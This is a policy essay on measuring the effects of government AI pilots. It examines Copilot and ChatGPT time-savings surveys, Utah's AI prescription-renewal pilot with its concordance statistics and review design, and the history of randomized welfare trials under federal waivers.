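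The evaluators then made two adjustments that Pennsylvania's survey did not. They counted time as lost rather than saved if a user had thrown away Copilot's output, or had done a task only because Copilot was available. The time saved per task fell from 2.1 hours to 0.5 for brainstorming, from 2.0 to 0.6 for data analysis, and from 1.5 to 1.3 for drafting documents. Generating images went from saving 1.5 hours to losing half an hour. Weighted by how often people did each task, the average saving fell from roughly an hour to a little under half an hour. The second adjustment is arguably too harsh, since an extra analysis may still be worth having.

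Users recorded just under five tasks a week each, so the adjusted figures come to about 25 minutes a day, close to the cross-government result of 26. The agreement suggests that the 26 minutes were not simply a product of careless survey design, but both numbers depend on users' guesses about how long a task would have taken without Copilot.

To check the guesses, the department watched six Copilot users and five non-users do short set tasks, and an analyst scored the results without knowing who had used Copilot. Accuracy scores ran from 1 to 5.

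| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Analyzing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Eleven people are far too few to support firm conclusions, and the two groups may have differed in skill. Still, the slide results show why time is a poor measure on its own. Copilot users finished almost eight minutes sooner but produced much less accurate work, and a survey about minutes saved would have counted this as a success. The Excel result also contradicts the diaries, in which users had reported saving time.

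The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, and the non-users it interviewed had not noticed their colleagues getting more done. It said that productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation and that it had collected little data on it, so this is weak evidence against a gain. Some users said they spent the saved time on more strategic work, and others took a lunchtime walk, which is good for them but doesn't speed up decisions.

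Two other departments went further. The Department for Work and Pensions surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 employees without a license, and adjusted for differences in job, grade and enthusiasm for AI. DWP (2026) estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. It had no pre-trial measurements and acknowledged that its adjustments may not have removed all the bias from people volunteering. For example, if two employees have the same job and the same stated interest in AI, the one with the more disorganized inbox has more reason to ask for a license. HMRC, the British tax authority, distributed 3,000 licenses at random across its roles. After adjusting for uneven use and for who answered the survey, it found a self-reported saving of about an hour a week, or 12 minutes a day, according to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*.

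The estimates fall from 26 minutes to 19 and then 12 as the designs get stricter. This doesn't prove that the stricter designs caused the drop, because the departments do different work and asked different questions, and even the lowest figure is self-reported. But we would expect this pattern if enthusiasm inflates the estimates from looser designs.

### A lottery for licenses

A state could produce better evidence than any of these pilots without spending much more. It would start in an office where employees handle similar cases and a computer system already logs them, such as one that processes license applications. Officials would invite everyone to apply for a chatbot license, then randomly choose half the applicants in each job type to get one. The rest would get theirs three or four months later. At the end of that period, the state would compare the two groups on cases closed per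 week, time to a decision, and errors that supervisors found in routine reviews.

The lottery's winners and losers would all be volunteers, so enthusiasm could not explain a difference between the two groups. The result would apply only to people who want the tool, but they are the ones who would get it if it stays optional. The comparison has to include every winner, even those who never open the chatbot. If the state dropped the nonusers, it would be comparing the more enthusiastic winners with all of the losers, which would reintroduce selection bias.

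The design also avoids most of the problem METR had, which was that its programmers could hold tasks back, because a case system records everyone's work whether they won or lost. Some people who lost would probably use a free chatbot on their own phones, which would make the measured effect too small, so the state should ask about it at the end.

A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

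n ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)²,

where δ is the smallest effect worth detecting and σ is how much output typically varies between workers. It gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. Suppose workers' output varies by 20% around the average, and that records from before the pilot reduce the unexplained variation to 12%. Detecting a 5% gain would then take 16 × (12/5)² ≈ 92 people in each group, or about 184 in all. Pennsylvania had 175. To detect a gain of 20%, which is about what 95 minutes a day would imply, the state would need only 16 people in each group even without the earlier records.

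Pennsylvania could have run such a lottery by choosing its first group at random instead of by hand. Even then, participants did many kinds of work, and offices don't routinely count things like how many good policy memos their staff write. For such jobs, a state could copy the British observed tasks, with more people, random assignment and the same blind scoring.

### When user reports are enough

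Pennsylvania's officials could fairly reply that they wanted to learn whether employees would use ChatGPT, for what, and where it would fail, rather than to estimate a precise effect. They got good answers from the pilot. ChatGPT had trouble with citations and with text from PDFs, and some employees were too busy to learn the tool. Maddy Dwyer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Nihill that other governments should treat this kind of research as a model instead of buying AI without clear goals. Her colleague Quinn Anex-Ries pointed out that it is better to find inaccuracies in a pilot than after every employee has the tool.

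Relying on user reports can also make economic sense. Suppose a license costs $40 a month and an hour of an employee's time costs the state $40. The license pays for itself if it saves one useful hour a month, or about 3 minutes per working day. Pennsylvania's participants could have overstated their savings thirtyfold and the state would still roughly break even. A controlled trial would hardly be worth running just to decide whether to renew a few hundred such licenses, particularly when anyone who finds the tool useless can stop using it.

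The argument assumes that people put the saved minutes to good use, that errors do little harm, and that people notice when a tool slows them down. The programmers in METR's study could choose not to use AI even when it was allowed, but they kept using it while it slowed them down. So continued use is some evidence of a tool's value, but it doesn't rule out a net loss. For low-risk drafting and summarizing with current tools, a net loss seems unlikely, and I wouldn't expect a state to regret buying a few hundred licenses.

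User reports are not enough when officials use them to make bigger decisions. Pennsylvania has since extended generative AI to thousands of employees, and Nebraska is taking its assistant statewide. If a legislature cut an agency's staff by a fifth because volunteers reported saving a fifth of their day, and nobody had checked that figure against case files, any error would harm residents.

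## Utah's AI prescription renewals: what the data can and cannot show

The office pilots depended on employees' guesses about their own time. Utah's prescription pilot produces better data because a doctor checks each of the AI's decisions and agrees or disagrees with it. Better data is also more important here, because an employee can throw away a bad draft, but a patient who gets the wrong pills may not know that anything is wrong.

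Utah and Doctronic signed their contract in October 2025, and the pilot began in December, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). The signed contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, lists 192 drugs, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

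A patient opens a free account, proves their identity through an outside verification company, and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The AI checks the name on the label and looks for newer prescriptions in Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. It then asks the patient whether the drug is working and about any side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and overdue lab tests. If it finds no problems, it recommends a renewal. If the records conflict or the case looks complicated, it passes the patient to a doctor ("escalation" in the contract). Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to one.

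### Three phases and no pass marks

The contract reduces doctors' involvement in stages. For the first 250 patients, a Utah-licensed doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacy, and doctors review every decision afterward. After that, doctors review 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

Journalists have described these phases differently. Fortune (2026), citing Doctronic's founders, reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication and then a random 10%. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* also gave 250 per class, and Fierce Healthcare put the 10% sampling in phase two. The contract's drug list has nine classes, so 250 per class would mean reviewing 2,250 renewals in advance. Sampling 10% in phase two would leave about 900 of the 1,000 patients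 without review.

The contract is more reliable than the founders' account. When state officials explained the pilot to the medical board in April, they also described a phase two in which a doctor reviews renewals soon after the AI issues them. The office's director can amend the plan in writing, so the founders may have been describing an earlier or intended version.

In phase one, the contract requires Doctronic to measure how often the AI approves a request, how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy, and the concordance rate, which is the share of cases in which a human reviewer agrees with the AI's recommendation. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, and phase three adds patient satisfaction and the time a renewal takes. The contract sets no passing score for any of these measures, and it does not specify a concordance rate at which the pilot would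 advance or end.

Officials came closest to setting a standard in their April letter to the board, the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic* (2026). They wrote that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" in phase one before phase two can start, and that the state can cancel the pilot if it misses safety benchmarks. But they gave no numerical threshold, so nobody can say whether a concordance rate of 91% is a pass. At that rate, the state would have had to hold the pilot back if it had set a threshold of 95% in advance, but could have let it proceed under a threshold of 90%.

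### The first results

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as lab results, in the remaining 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctors thought 69% of the escalated cases needed a doctor and 31% did not.

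The table applies the figures to 1,000 requests to show how they fit together. It counts "overly cautious" escalations as prescriptions the doctor would have renewed, and requests for more information as prescriptions the doctor would not have renewed yet.

| | Doctor would renew | Doctor would not renew yet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI escalated the case | 87 | 193 | 280 |
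| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

The AI and the doctor agreed on 848 of the 1,000 requests (655 + 193), or about 85%. But doctors would have renewed 742 of the requests, so a program that renewed every request would have agreed with them 74% of the time.

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. It compares the agreement observed with the agreement expected if the AI and the doctors had each kept their overall renewal rates but made their choices independently. That expected agreement is

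0.72 × 0.742 + 0.28 × 0.258 ≈ 0.606,

and kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the AI covered:

κ = (0.848 − 0.606) / (1 − 0.606) ≈ 0.61.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The program that renews everything scores 0. So the AI was distinguishing routine cases from doubtful ones, but it fell well short of matching the doctors case by case.

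The table also shows that doctors thought 258 of the 1,000 requests weren't ready for renewal, and that the AI recommended renewing 65 of those, or a quarter. Many of those 65 recommendations may have been harmless, since a doctor who asks for a lab result often finds that it is normal. Doctronic's own analyses, which it sent to the state in the first months, rated the disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Still, an AI that works alone has to catch the doubtful cases, so the share it misses matters more for safety than the headline figure of 91%, which doesn't measure this.

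Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget reported how many cases the percentages are based on, but Fierce Healthcare described the sample as small. The pilot was still in phase one, which covers 250 patients, although one patient can renew several drugs. If there were 200 cases, then allowing only for chance, the true rate of agreement on renewals could be anywhere from about 85% to 95%, and the true share of over-cautious escalations from about 20% to 44%.

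Even so, the pilot's figures are more relevant than the one Doctronic cited in its proposal. That figure came from the company's own study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Treating a new sore throat is a different task from judging whether someone should stay on a blood-pressure drug, and the pilot's figures, though lower, come from the task the company wants to automate.

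The AI will also change. Doctronic's Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. Tuning could help if it removes only needless escalations. If the AI renewed all 87 of those cases and nothing else changed, doctors would object to 65 of 807 renewals, or 8%. But if it escalated half as many cases without getting better at telling which ones need a doctor, it would also renew about 97 cases that did need one, and doctors would object to 162 of 860 renewals, nearly 19%. Nobody can tell from the May figures which would happen, so each substantial change needs a new round of full review. State officials don't seem to be in a hurry to make such changes, since they called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system in the data sheet.

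### Why a second look raised the rate to 97%

The state also reported that in 97% of cases either the first or the second reviewing doctor found the renewal appropriate. The second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had asked for more information. This procedure can raise the agreement rate but can't lower it, because nobody rechecked the cases where the first doctor had agreed with the AI. If the second doctor had tossed a coin, the rate would still have risen from 91% to about 95.5%.

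We can estimate the result if a second doctor had reviewed every case. The second doctors overruled about two thirds of the first doctors' objections, which raised approvals from 91 to 97 of every 100 recommended renewals. If the two doctors were equally strict on average, the second would probably also have objected to about 6 of the 91 renewals that the first approved. Both doctors would then have approved 85 in 100, at least one would have approved 97, and both would have objected to 3. The state published the 97 figure, the most favorable of these.

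Part of the estimate favors Doctronic. The two doctors would have agreed with each other on 85 + 3 = 88 cases in 100, slightly fewer than the 91 on which the first doctor agreed with the AI. Officials similarly told the medical board, in slides titled *State of Utah's Healthcare AI*, that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. If doctors often disagree about whether a renewal needs a lab test, it's unreasonable to expect an AI to agree with all of them. But the comparison isn't fair, because the doctors didn't judge the cases independently of the AI.

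### What the reviewers saw

The reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic and checked renewals that the AI had already recommended, so they knew its answer before giving their own. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when they might have decided otherwise alone, which is called automation bias. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warned Utah that doctors under pressure to work quickly could start rubber-stamping the AI's recommendations.

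Doctors disagreed with 15% of the AI's decisions, so they were not simply approving everything. But they may still have objected less often than they would have without seeing the AI's answer. The state could measure this bias cheaply by hiding the answer from the reviewer in a randomly chosen half of cases. If doctors wanted more information in 9% of cases when they saw the answer and in 14% when they didn't, the difference would be an estimate of the bias. Officials could also include invented patients whose records contain a known danger, such as a new drug that interacts badly with the old one, and count how many the AI and the reviewers each miss.

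The doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, a deeper problem that hiding the answer wouldn't fix. If a patient forgets to mention a new kidney disease, the AI may wrongly recommend a renewal, the doctor may agree, and the case would count as a success. Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs the medical board, said that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their medical history or situation has changed (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026, reprinted from the Associated Press).

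The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's May 6 *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that Surescripts shows which prescriptions a patient has filled, while an electronic health record can also show lab trends, new diagnoses, a recent pregnancy or a hospital discharge. It acknowledges that this missing history matters most in managing chronic disease, the purpose of most of these drugs. But it also argues that ordinary renewals are often no better informed, because covering doctors approve refills from a queue with little individual review and Utah pharmacists may give an emergency refill without contacting a doctor.

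This counts strongly in the pilot's favor, because the AI should be compared with the renewal the patient would otherwise have received. The office could have tested this by asking independent doctors to review a few hundred ordinary clinic renewals and a few hundred AI renewals, with the full health record but without knowing which were which. A concordance rate can't replace that comparison, because ordinary care has no equivalent rate.

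Officials recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health records or accept a free telehealth visit, and record why any declined. They chose not to recommend requiring access to records because they worried it would exclude the people the service could help most, citing an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. This is a reasonable trade-off between safety and access, but it leaves the data weakest for patients with no doctor, because no other record exists to check their answers against.

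### How much safety a small pilot can establish

The more patients a program covers without a serious incident, the stronger the evidence that it is safe. Under the rule of three, the calculation used earlier, *n* uses without serious harm rule out only rates above about 3/*n*. In Utah's phases, that limit is 1.2% after 250 patients and 0.24% after 1,250.

Even if Doctronic finished its first two phases without a serious mistake, the state couldn't rule out a rate of nearly 1 in 400, which would mean up to 240 serious mistakes in 100,000 renewals. The true rate could easily be far lower, but the pilot would not have shown that.

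During phase one, a clean safety record reflects the performance of the AI and the doctors together. To evaluate the AI alone, the state has to count the dangerous renewals that doctors stopped, so the risk ratings of cases where the doctor and the AI disagreed are more useful than a lack of incidents.

The count is also small for high-risk drugs. With 250 patients and 192 drugs, the average is about 1.3 patients per drug. The contract lists five drugs that prevent clots, including apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause dangerous bleeding. If patients were spread evenly across the list, about seven would take one of the five, and seven renewals without a serious mistake are compatible with a true rate of serious mistakes as high as about one in three. The 250 reviews per class that the founders described would have been a better design, although the contract doesn't require it.

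Phase three wouldn't make up for the small numbers quickly. If the AI renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month and made one serious mistake in every 1,000, it would make about 12 a year. Doctors reviewing a random 5% of renewals would miss all 12 slightly more than half the time. Doctronic would have to process 300,000 to 600,000 renewals for doctors to review 30,000, the number needed to rule out a serious mistake rate of 1 in 10,000.

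Doctronic must also report any harm it learns of, but it may not learn about a patient who is treated for bleeding at a hospital unfamiliar with the company. People on blood thinners sometimes bleed no matter who renewed the prescription, so even a complete count would need a comparison with similar patients who got their renewals elsewhere.

The clearest safety improvement so far came from doctors reviewing the drug list. Clinical experts had removed several risky drugs before launch but left flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly criticized the list, the office proposed in May to drop flecainide, and according to the state's slides, one drug has since been removed from Doctronic's list. The office also proposed that patients on three anti-clotting drugs answer questions about bleeding before each refill, see a doctor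 at about 90 days, and have a doctor review their case twice a year after that. A pilot of this size would have been unlikely to detect any of these dangers in its own data.

### What the state did not measure

When the pilot began, officials said they would track medication adherence, access, safety, workflow and cost (Medical Economics, 2026). Adherence, which means taking a medicine as prescribed, was the main reason for the pilot. Doctronic's Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that non-adherence causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States.

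After three months, the state lacked "robust evidence on benefits" because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases, when it would know more about safety. Instead it offered anecdotes about 24-hour availability, help in several languages and convenience for pharmacists. Checking safety first is sensible, but the pilot was still in phase one in the autumn, with most of its 12 months gone, and had not reached the phases that would measure most of its benefits. The contract schedules a separate review of clinical outcomes only in phase three, once a year.

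Several of the benefits would be hard to measure even then.

Pavelle attributed about 30% of patients' failure to take medicine as prescribed to friction in getting a prescription. In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Sara Gerke and two colleagues pointed out that cost, side effects, complicated regimens and poor understanding of health information also stop people from taking their medicine, and that automatic renewal addresses none of these. Gerke accepted in the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Autonomous AI-based drug prescribing rife with potential problems* that such programs "may meaningfully increase patient adherence in certain cases". Data would be needed to show which cases those are and how many there are.

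Comparing Doctronic's users with other patients wouldn't show whether the service helps people keep taking their medication, because people who photograph a pill bottle and answer a chatbot's questions to keep taking a drug are probably already more likely than average to take it as prescribed. The state's memorandum lists "an unknown self-selection bias in users" among the reasons nobody can yet be confident that the service is safe and effective.

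Utah could instead choose some pharmacies at random to tell patients who have run out of refills about the service, then compare the records of all those patients with the records at other pharmacies. But if one patient in ten used the service and it increased the share of days on which they had their medicine by 10 percentage points, the average across all patients would rise by only 1 point. If that share has a standard deviation of 30 points across patients, the trial would need 16 × (30/1)² = 14,400 patients in each group, by the rule of thumb used earlier for chatbot licenses. It would need somewhat more because patients at the same pharmacy resemble one another. A pilot of 1,250 patients is too small, so Utah would need either a much larger program or a target group with worse access to doctors.

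**Missed check-ups.** Doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in, and may then notice unrelated problems. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, warned that the AI could remove this occasion for preventive care. Utah reduces the risk by limiting how many times a patient can renew without seeing a clinician. The size of the loss depends on how many users have a doctor who insists on a yearly visit, which they might now skip, and how many have no regular doctor and so no check-up to miss. The state could measure this by comparing users' medical visits over the following year with those of similar patients, but it has published no such figures.

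The pilot was meant to reduce clinicians' workload, but in phase one a doctor still reads every case. Doctronic could time these reviews and compare them with ordinary renewals to get a first estimate of the time that partial automation saves. The May results, as reported, include no data on time or cost.

### The dispute over whether to continue

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed the April letter asking the state to suspend the program. They argued that each refill needs a new clinical decision about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who refill without one can stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

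State officials refused the next day, saying that a licensed doctor reviewed every refill in phase one, so the program already met the standard of care. They also said that several medical professionals had reviewed the program before launch, and they invited the board to examine the pilot's concordance rates and help vet later proposals.

The state's reply is a good reason not to suspend phase one, since a patient whose renewal a doctor has approved is in much the same position as any telehealth patient. But it doesn't support phase two, because the board asked whether software can make these decisions and the state answered that doctors were making them. The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine doctors, said that concordance rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently.

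Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah should have demanded data on prescription refills before the system went live. Mello had also criticized how little was known about the system's performance at launch. Phase one partly meets this criticism, because it tests the system on real patients while a doctor makes the final decision. It meets the criticism fully only if poor results can stop the pilot from advancing, so the missing pass marks matter.

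Gerke and colleagues also doubted that the arrangement is legal. Federal law requires a practitioner "licensed by law" to authorize refills, and Gerke takes that to mean a human. A state's promise not to enforce its own rules doesn't change federal law, and the U.S. Food and Drug Administration had not authorized any AI chatbot as of July. The legal question becomes more pressing in phase two, when no doctor approves the renewal in advance.

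Some of the criticism changed the pilot. Mello had objected that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed responsibility for errors. In May the office found a clause stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and a limit on damages of $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for AI renewals. Such terms affect the evidence as well as patients' rights, because the state relies partly on complaints to learn about harm, and people who think they can't sue may not complain.

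Mello also pointed out in March that Utah had no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's findings. The state published its first results in May and has since begun an outside evaluation and a third-party check of the company's reported data. Mello is now listed among the state's health AI advisers. The May results rely on the judgment of Doctronic's doctors, so they can't replace the outside evaluation. The data check could confirm that the company correctly counted how often its doctors agreed with the AI, but not that the doctors were right. To test that, the outside evaluators would have to judge a sample of cases again, with fuller medical records and without seeing the AI's answers.

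### Where the pilot stood in late 2026

The Associated Press reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The state's register still listed the pilot in phase one on October 5, according to *Doctronic + Utah's AI Prescription Pilot (2026)*, a post on iatroX's company blog (2026). Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that Utah had by then also approved AI pilots by three other health companies.

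The long first phase has two likely explanations. Fewer than 250 patients may have used the service in about ten months, or less than one a day. At that rate, phase two's 1,000 patients would take more than three years. Or the service may have passed 250 patients and the state may have kept doctors in charge anyway, which would suggest that officials were treating the move to phase two as a real decision. Publishing the number of patients would show which explanation is correct.

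The contract's 12-month term began when the parties signed it, so it was due to end around October 24, 2026. News reports usually count from the January announcement instead. Doctronic could request one extension of up to a year, at least 30 days before the term ended. It's unclear whether the company did so and whether Utah agreed. If the agreement ended in October, Doctronic had 30 days to give the state a final report on how people used the system, including any harm, lawsuits and complaints. The contract doesn't require the report to include an estimate of whether patients were better off.

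## What happened when federal waivers required states to evaluate

Utah excuses a company from certain state laws and asks for data in return. The federal government has long made a similar bargain with the states in programs far larger than any AI pilot, including Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), the country's main cash welfare program until 1996, and Medicaid, which provides health insurance to people with low incomes. Federal and state governments shared the cost of both, and federal law set many of the rules. Section 1115 of the Social Security Act, which dates from 1962, lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services waive some of those rules so that a state can try something else.

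The legal test is loose. A state must propose an "experimental, pilot, or demonstration project" that the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) judges likely to promote the program's objectives. For a long time almost every proposal passed. Bennett and Sullivan (1993), in *Disentitling the Poor*, searched AFDC records and found no case before August 30, 1993 in which HHS had refused a state's request. HHS instead influenced projects through the conditions it attached to approval. It came to require randomized trials for welfare projects but accepted much weaker evaluations for Medicaid projects, which it approved under the same section of the law.

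### How a budget rule led to control groups

The federal government paid a share of each state's AFDC spending, with no ceiling, so a state reform that raised welfare costs would raise federal costs too. Federal budget officials wanted protection against this, and by George H. W. Bush's presidency the government had adopted a principle of cost neutrality, under which a demonstration could not increase federal costs.

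It is hard to tell from a state's accounts whether new welfare rules raised federal costs, because the number of families on welfare also rises and falls with the economy. Officials needed to know what the same families would have cost under the old rules. Wiseman's *Welfare reform in the states* describes how the state kept a randomly chosen group of families under the old rules. HHS then compared the federal cost per family in that group, including Medicaid and other related benefits, with the cost under the new rules. If families under the new rules cost more, the state generally had to pay the whole difference.

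Suppose that over five years an average family in the control group costs the federal government $20,000 and an average family under the reform costs $20,300. If the reform covers 30,000 families, the state owes

$300 × 30,000 = $9 million.

A recession that raised both averages equally would not increase the bill. Both sides had a financial reason to want an accurate estimate. Federal officials would not accept one that was too low, the state would not accept one that was too high, and a lottery favored neither. Evaluators could also use the control group to compare employment and earnings, which mattered more to most people than federal costs did.

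Wiseman also saw problems with the rule. A training program that cost $1,500 per family at the start and saved $400 a year from the second year on would be $700 over budget after three years but $100 ahead after five, so a state with a three-year waiver would avoid it. A state could also pass the test by pairing an expensive new service with a cut in benefits. And because the rule concerned the total cost of a reform, evaluators tended to measure whole packages. If a state changed its work requirements, its benefit formula and its rules for teenage parents, a good trial would show the combined effect of the three changes, but other states would not know which one to copy.

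### The states that agreed before they had to

HHS and the White House budget office pushed for random assignment for five years before making it a firm condition of welfare waivers in 1992, according to Gueron (2015), in *The Politics and Practice of Social Experiments*. The trials that most influenced policy were already under way or finished by then, so the waiver rule gets more credit for them than it deserves. Gueron led MDRC, the nonprofit research firm that ran many of those trials, and acknowledges that she is not an impartial observer. The chapter draws on *Fighting for Reliable Evidence*, a history she wrote with Howard Rolston, who had pressed for the trials from inside HHS.

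MDRC's first large trial began in 1975 and had no connection to waivers. It offered a year of structured, paid work to people who had trouble finding jobs. The table shows the percentage of each group who had a job at some point between the 19th and 27th months after the lottery.

| Group | Offered the program | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mothers on AFDC | 49.1 | 40.6 | 8.5 |
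| Former addicts | 56.5 | 53.0 | 3.5 |
| Former offenders | 56.5 | 53.3 | 3.2 |
| Young school dropouts | 62.6 | 62.6 | 0.0 |

The mothers had the lowest employment rate of any group in the program, but they were the only group with a statistically significant gain. The dropouts had the highest rate and gained nothing, because the same share would have found work anyway. An official who judged the program by how many participants got jobs would have kept the part serving the dropouts and cut the part serving the mothers.

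In 1981 Congress gave states more freedom to require welfare recipients to work or look for work. The Reagan administration, already convinced that such requirements helped, ended most federal funding for evaluation. MDRC took Brandeis's image of states as laboratories literally and set out to test the governors' new programs in randomized trials. It tried to recruit about 30 states over two years and signed up eight. The trials covered 28,500 people. The Ford Foundation gave $3.6 million, which MDRC hoped to double with other money, and the doubled sum would come to about $250 per person. MDRC kept costs low by measuring results from records that the states already kept instead of interviewing people. A state AI office with no budget of its own could also use existing records.

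The welfare commissioners who agreed to trials had little to gain politically. Some suspected that the job placements they usually reported overstated their success, and MDRC offered them a subsidized way to meet a still-vague federal requirement for independent assessment. Their trials showed gains of 5 to 10 percentage points, while governors elsewhere boasted of moving tens of thousands of people from welfare into jobs. Most of those people would have left welfare anyway, but that was hard to explain in a newspaper. Staff in the states with trials begged MDRC for political cover, but no state dropped out.

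Opposition was much fiercer when California and Florida used lotteries to evaluate programs meant for everyone. Critics in California called MDRC's staff Nazis. Florida newspapers accused the state of treating welfare recipients like guinea pigs, and the legislature nearly banned control groups. Officials in both states held firm. Don Winstead, who ran Florida's evaluation, argued that before putting thousands of people through a program "we ought to be willing to find out whether or not it works". The dispute was finally settled in both states because neither could afford to serve everyone. Some eligible people would miss out either way, and legislators came to see a lottery as the fair way to choose.

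### Riverside County's results and who copied them

California's program, Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN), required welfare recipients to look for work or take part in education or training. MDRC's *GAIN* followed 33,000 people in six counties for at least three years after they entered the program between early 1988 and mid-1990. Riverside County stood out, raising average earnings over three years by $3,113, or 49%, and cutting welfare payments by $1,983, or 15%, according to the Washington State Institute for Public Policy's *Welfare Reform Notes*. It also had the lowest net cost per participant, at $1,597 against a six-county average of $3,422.

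The 49% increase in earnings changed participants' lives less than the percentage suggests. If $3,113 was 49% of what the control group earned, that group earned about $6,350 over three years, or a little over $2,100 a year. Participants' earnings rose by $3,113 and their welfare checks fell by $1,983, which left them with about $1,130 more, or $31 a month, before taxes and any loss of food stamps. The government did better, saving more in welfare payments than the program cost. People can use a trial like this to support different political arguments, depending on whether they want to reduce welfare spending or poverty.

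Three of the other counties had smaller gains in earnings and smaller welfare savings than Riverside, and Los Angeles and Tulare each had only one of the two. Riverside's staff had told everyone to take a job quickly and had worked hard to find job openings, while most of the other counties put more weight on basic education. As Gueron points out, the comparison between counties was not an experiment. MDRC had used a lottery within each county to decide who entered the program, but nobody had randomly chosen which counties would emphasize jobs, and Riverside might have had a better job market, more employable recipients or better managers. Observers still concluded that states should emphasize jobs over schooling, and HHS set out to test that conclusion by randomly assigning people at three sites to a job-first program, an education-first program or a control group.

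Other states did not wait for that check. MDRC published its three-year results in June 1994, and by August the Washington State institute was recommending that other states replicate Riverside's model to find out whether it worked in other economic and demographic settings. Gueron credits the finding with helping to transform state programs, which moved toward quick employment.

The long-term results came too late to influence that decision. In *Evaluating the Differential Effects of Alternative Welfare-to-Work Training Components* (2006), Joseph Hotz, Guido Imbens and Jacob Klerman followed people from four of the six counties for nine years. They adjusted for differences between the counties in recipients' backgrounds and local job markets. To check the adjustment, they compared the control groups, which had not taken part in GAIN and so should look alike in every county if the adjustment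 worked. The job-first approach did better in the early years, but training in skills did better later on. This finding depends on statistical adjustment, so it is weaker evidence than a lottery would provide, but it is plausible because a course delays a person's first paycheck and may raise later ones. States had copied the program that did best of the six over three years, but which approach worked best apparently changed with time.

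### Whether the trials changed policy

Gueron makes a strong case that the welfare trials influenced national policy. Ron Haskins, who led the Republican staff on the House welfare subcommittee, called them "the best story I know of how research influenced policy". People on both sides accepted the numbers, partly because anyone can understand the difference between two averages. Erica Baum, who drafted the Senate's version of the 1988 welfare law, valued that ordinary staff had run the programs in ordinary offices in many states, because earlier pilots had often succeeded under experts and failed elsewhere.

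*The dissemination and utilization of welfare-to-work experiments in state policymaking* (Greenberg, Mandell and Onstott, 2000) surveyed state officials by telephone about trials of GAIN, Florida's program and a New York program that rewarded welfare recipients for working and obtaining child support. The officials knew of all three trials, but none had a decisive effect on what their states did. GAIN and the New York program had subtler effects. Officials cared much more about how a program ran from day to day and whether it made sense on its face, could get a federal waiver or would meet serious political resistance.

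These accounts are compatible. An official who already wants to require work has little use for an estimate of how much the requirement raises earnings, but needs to know how many caseworkers to hire. The survey weakens the idea that states learn from one another's measured results, because this was close to the best case for such learning. The trials were large, well run, relevant and widely known, and the officials still said that other information mattered more. They may have underrated the trials' influence, since a finding can shape what seems sensible to people who have forgotten where they heard it.

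Timing also limited the trials' influence. Wiseman pointed out that the evaluation of the 1988 law's main work program began only in 1991 and was unlikely to show the program's effects before 1994, when politicians would have moved on. By August 1996 the government had approved AFDC waivers for 43 states, according to *Approaches to Evaluating Welfare Reform* (1996), from ASPE, HHS's planning and evaluation office. Many of the newer demonstrations had years left to run when Congress abolished AFDC that month and gave states fixed grants instead, with strict work requirements and time limits on benefits. Gueron says that central parts of both the 1988 and 1996 laws rested on hunches that went far beyond the trials' findings. Legislators also drew different conclusions from the findings they did use. In 1988 the modest gains encouraged them to spend more on programs like those in the trials,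 but in 1996 some took the same gains as proof that welfare needed a shock.

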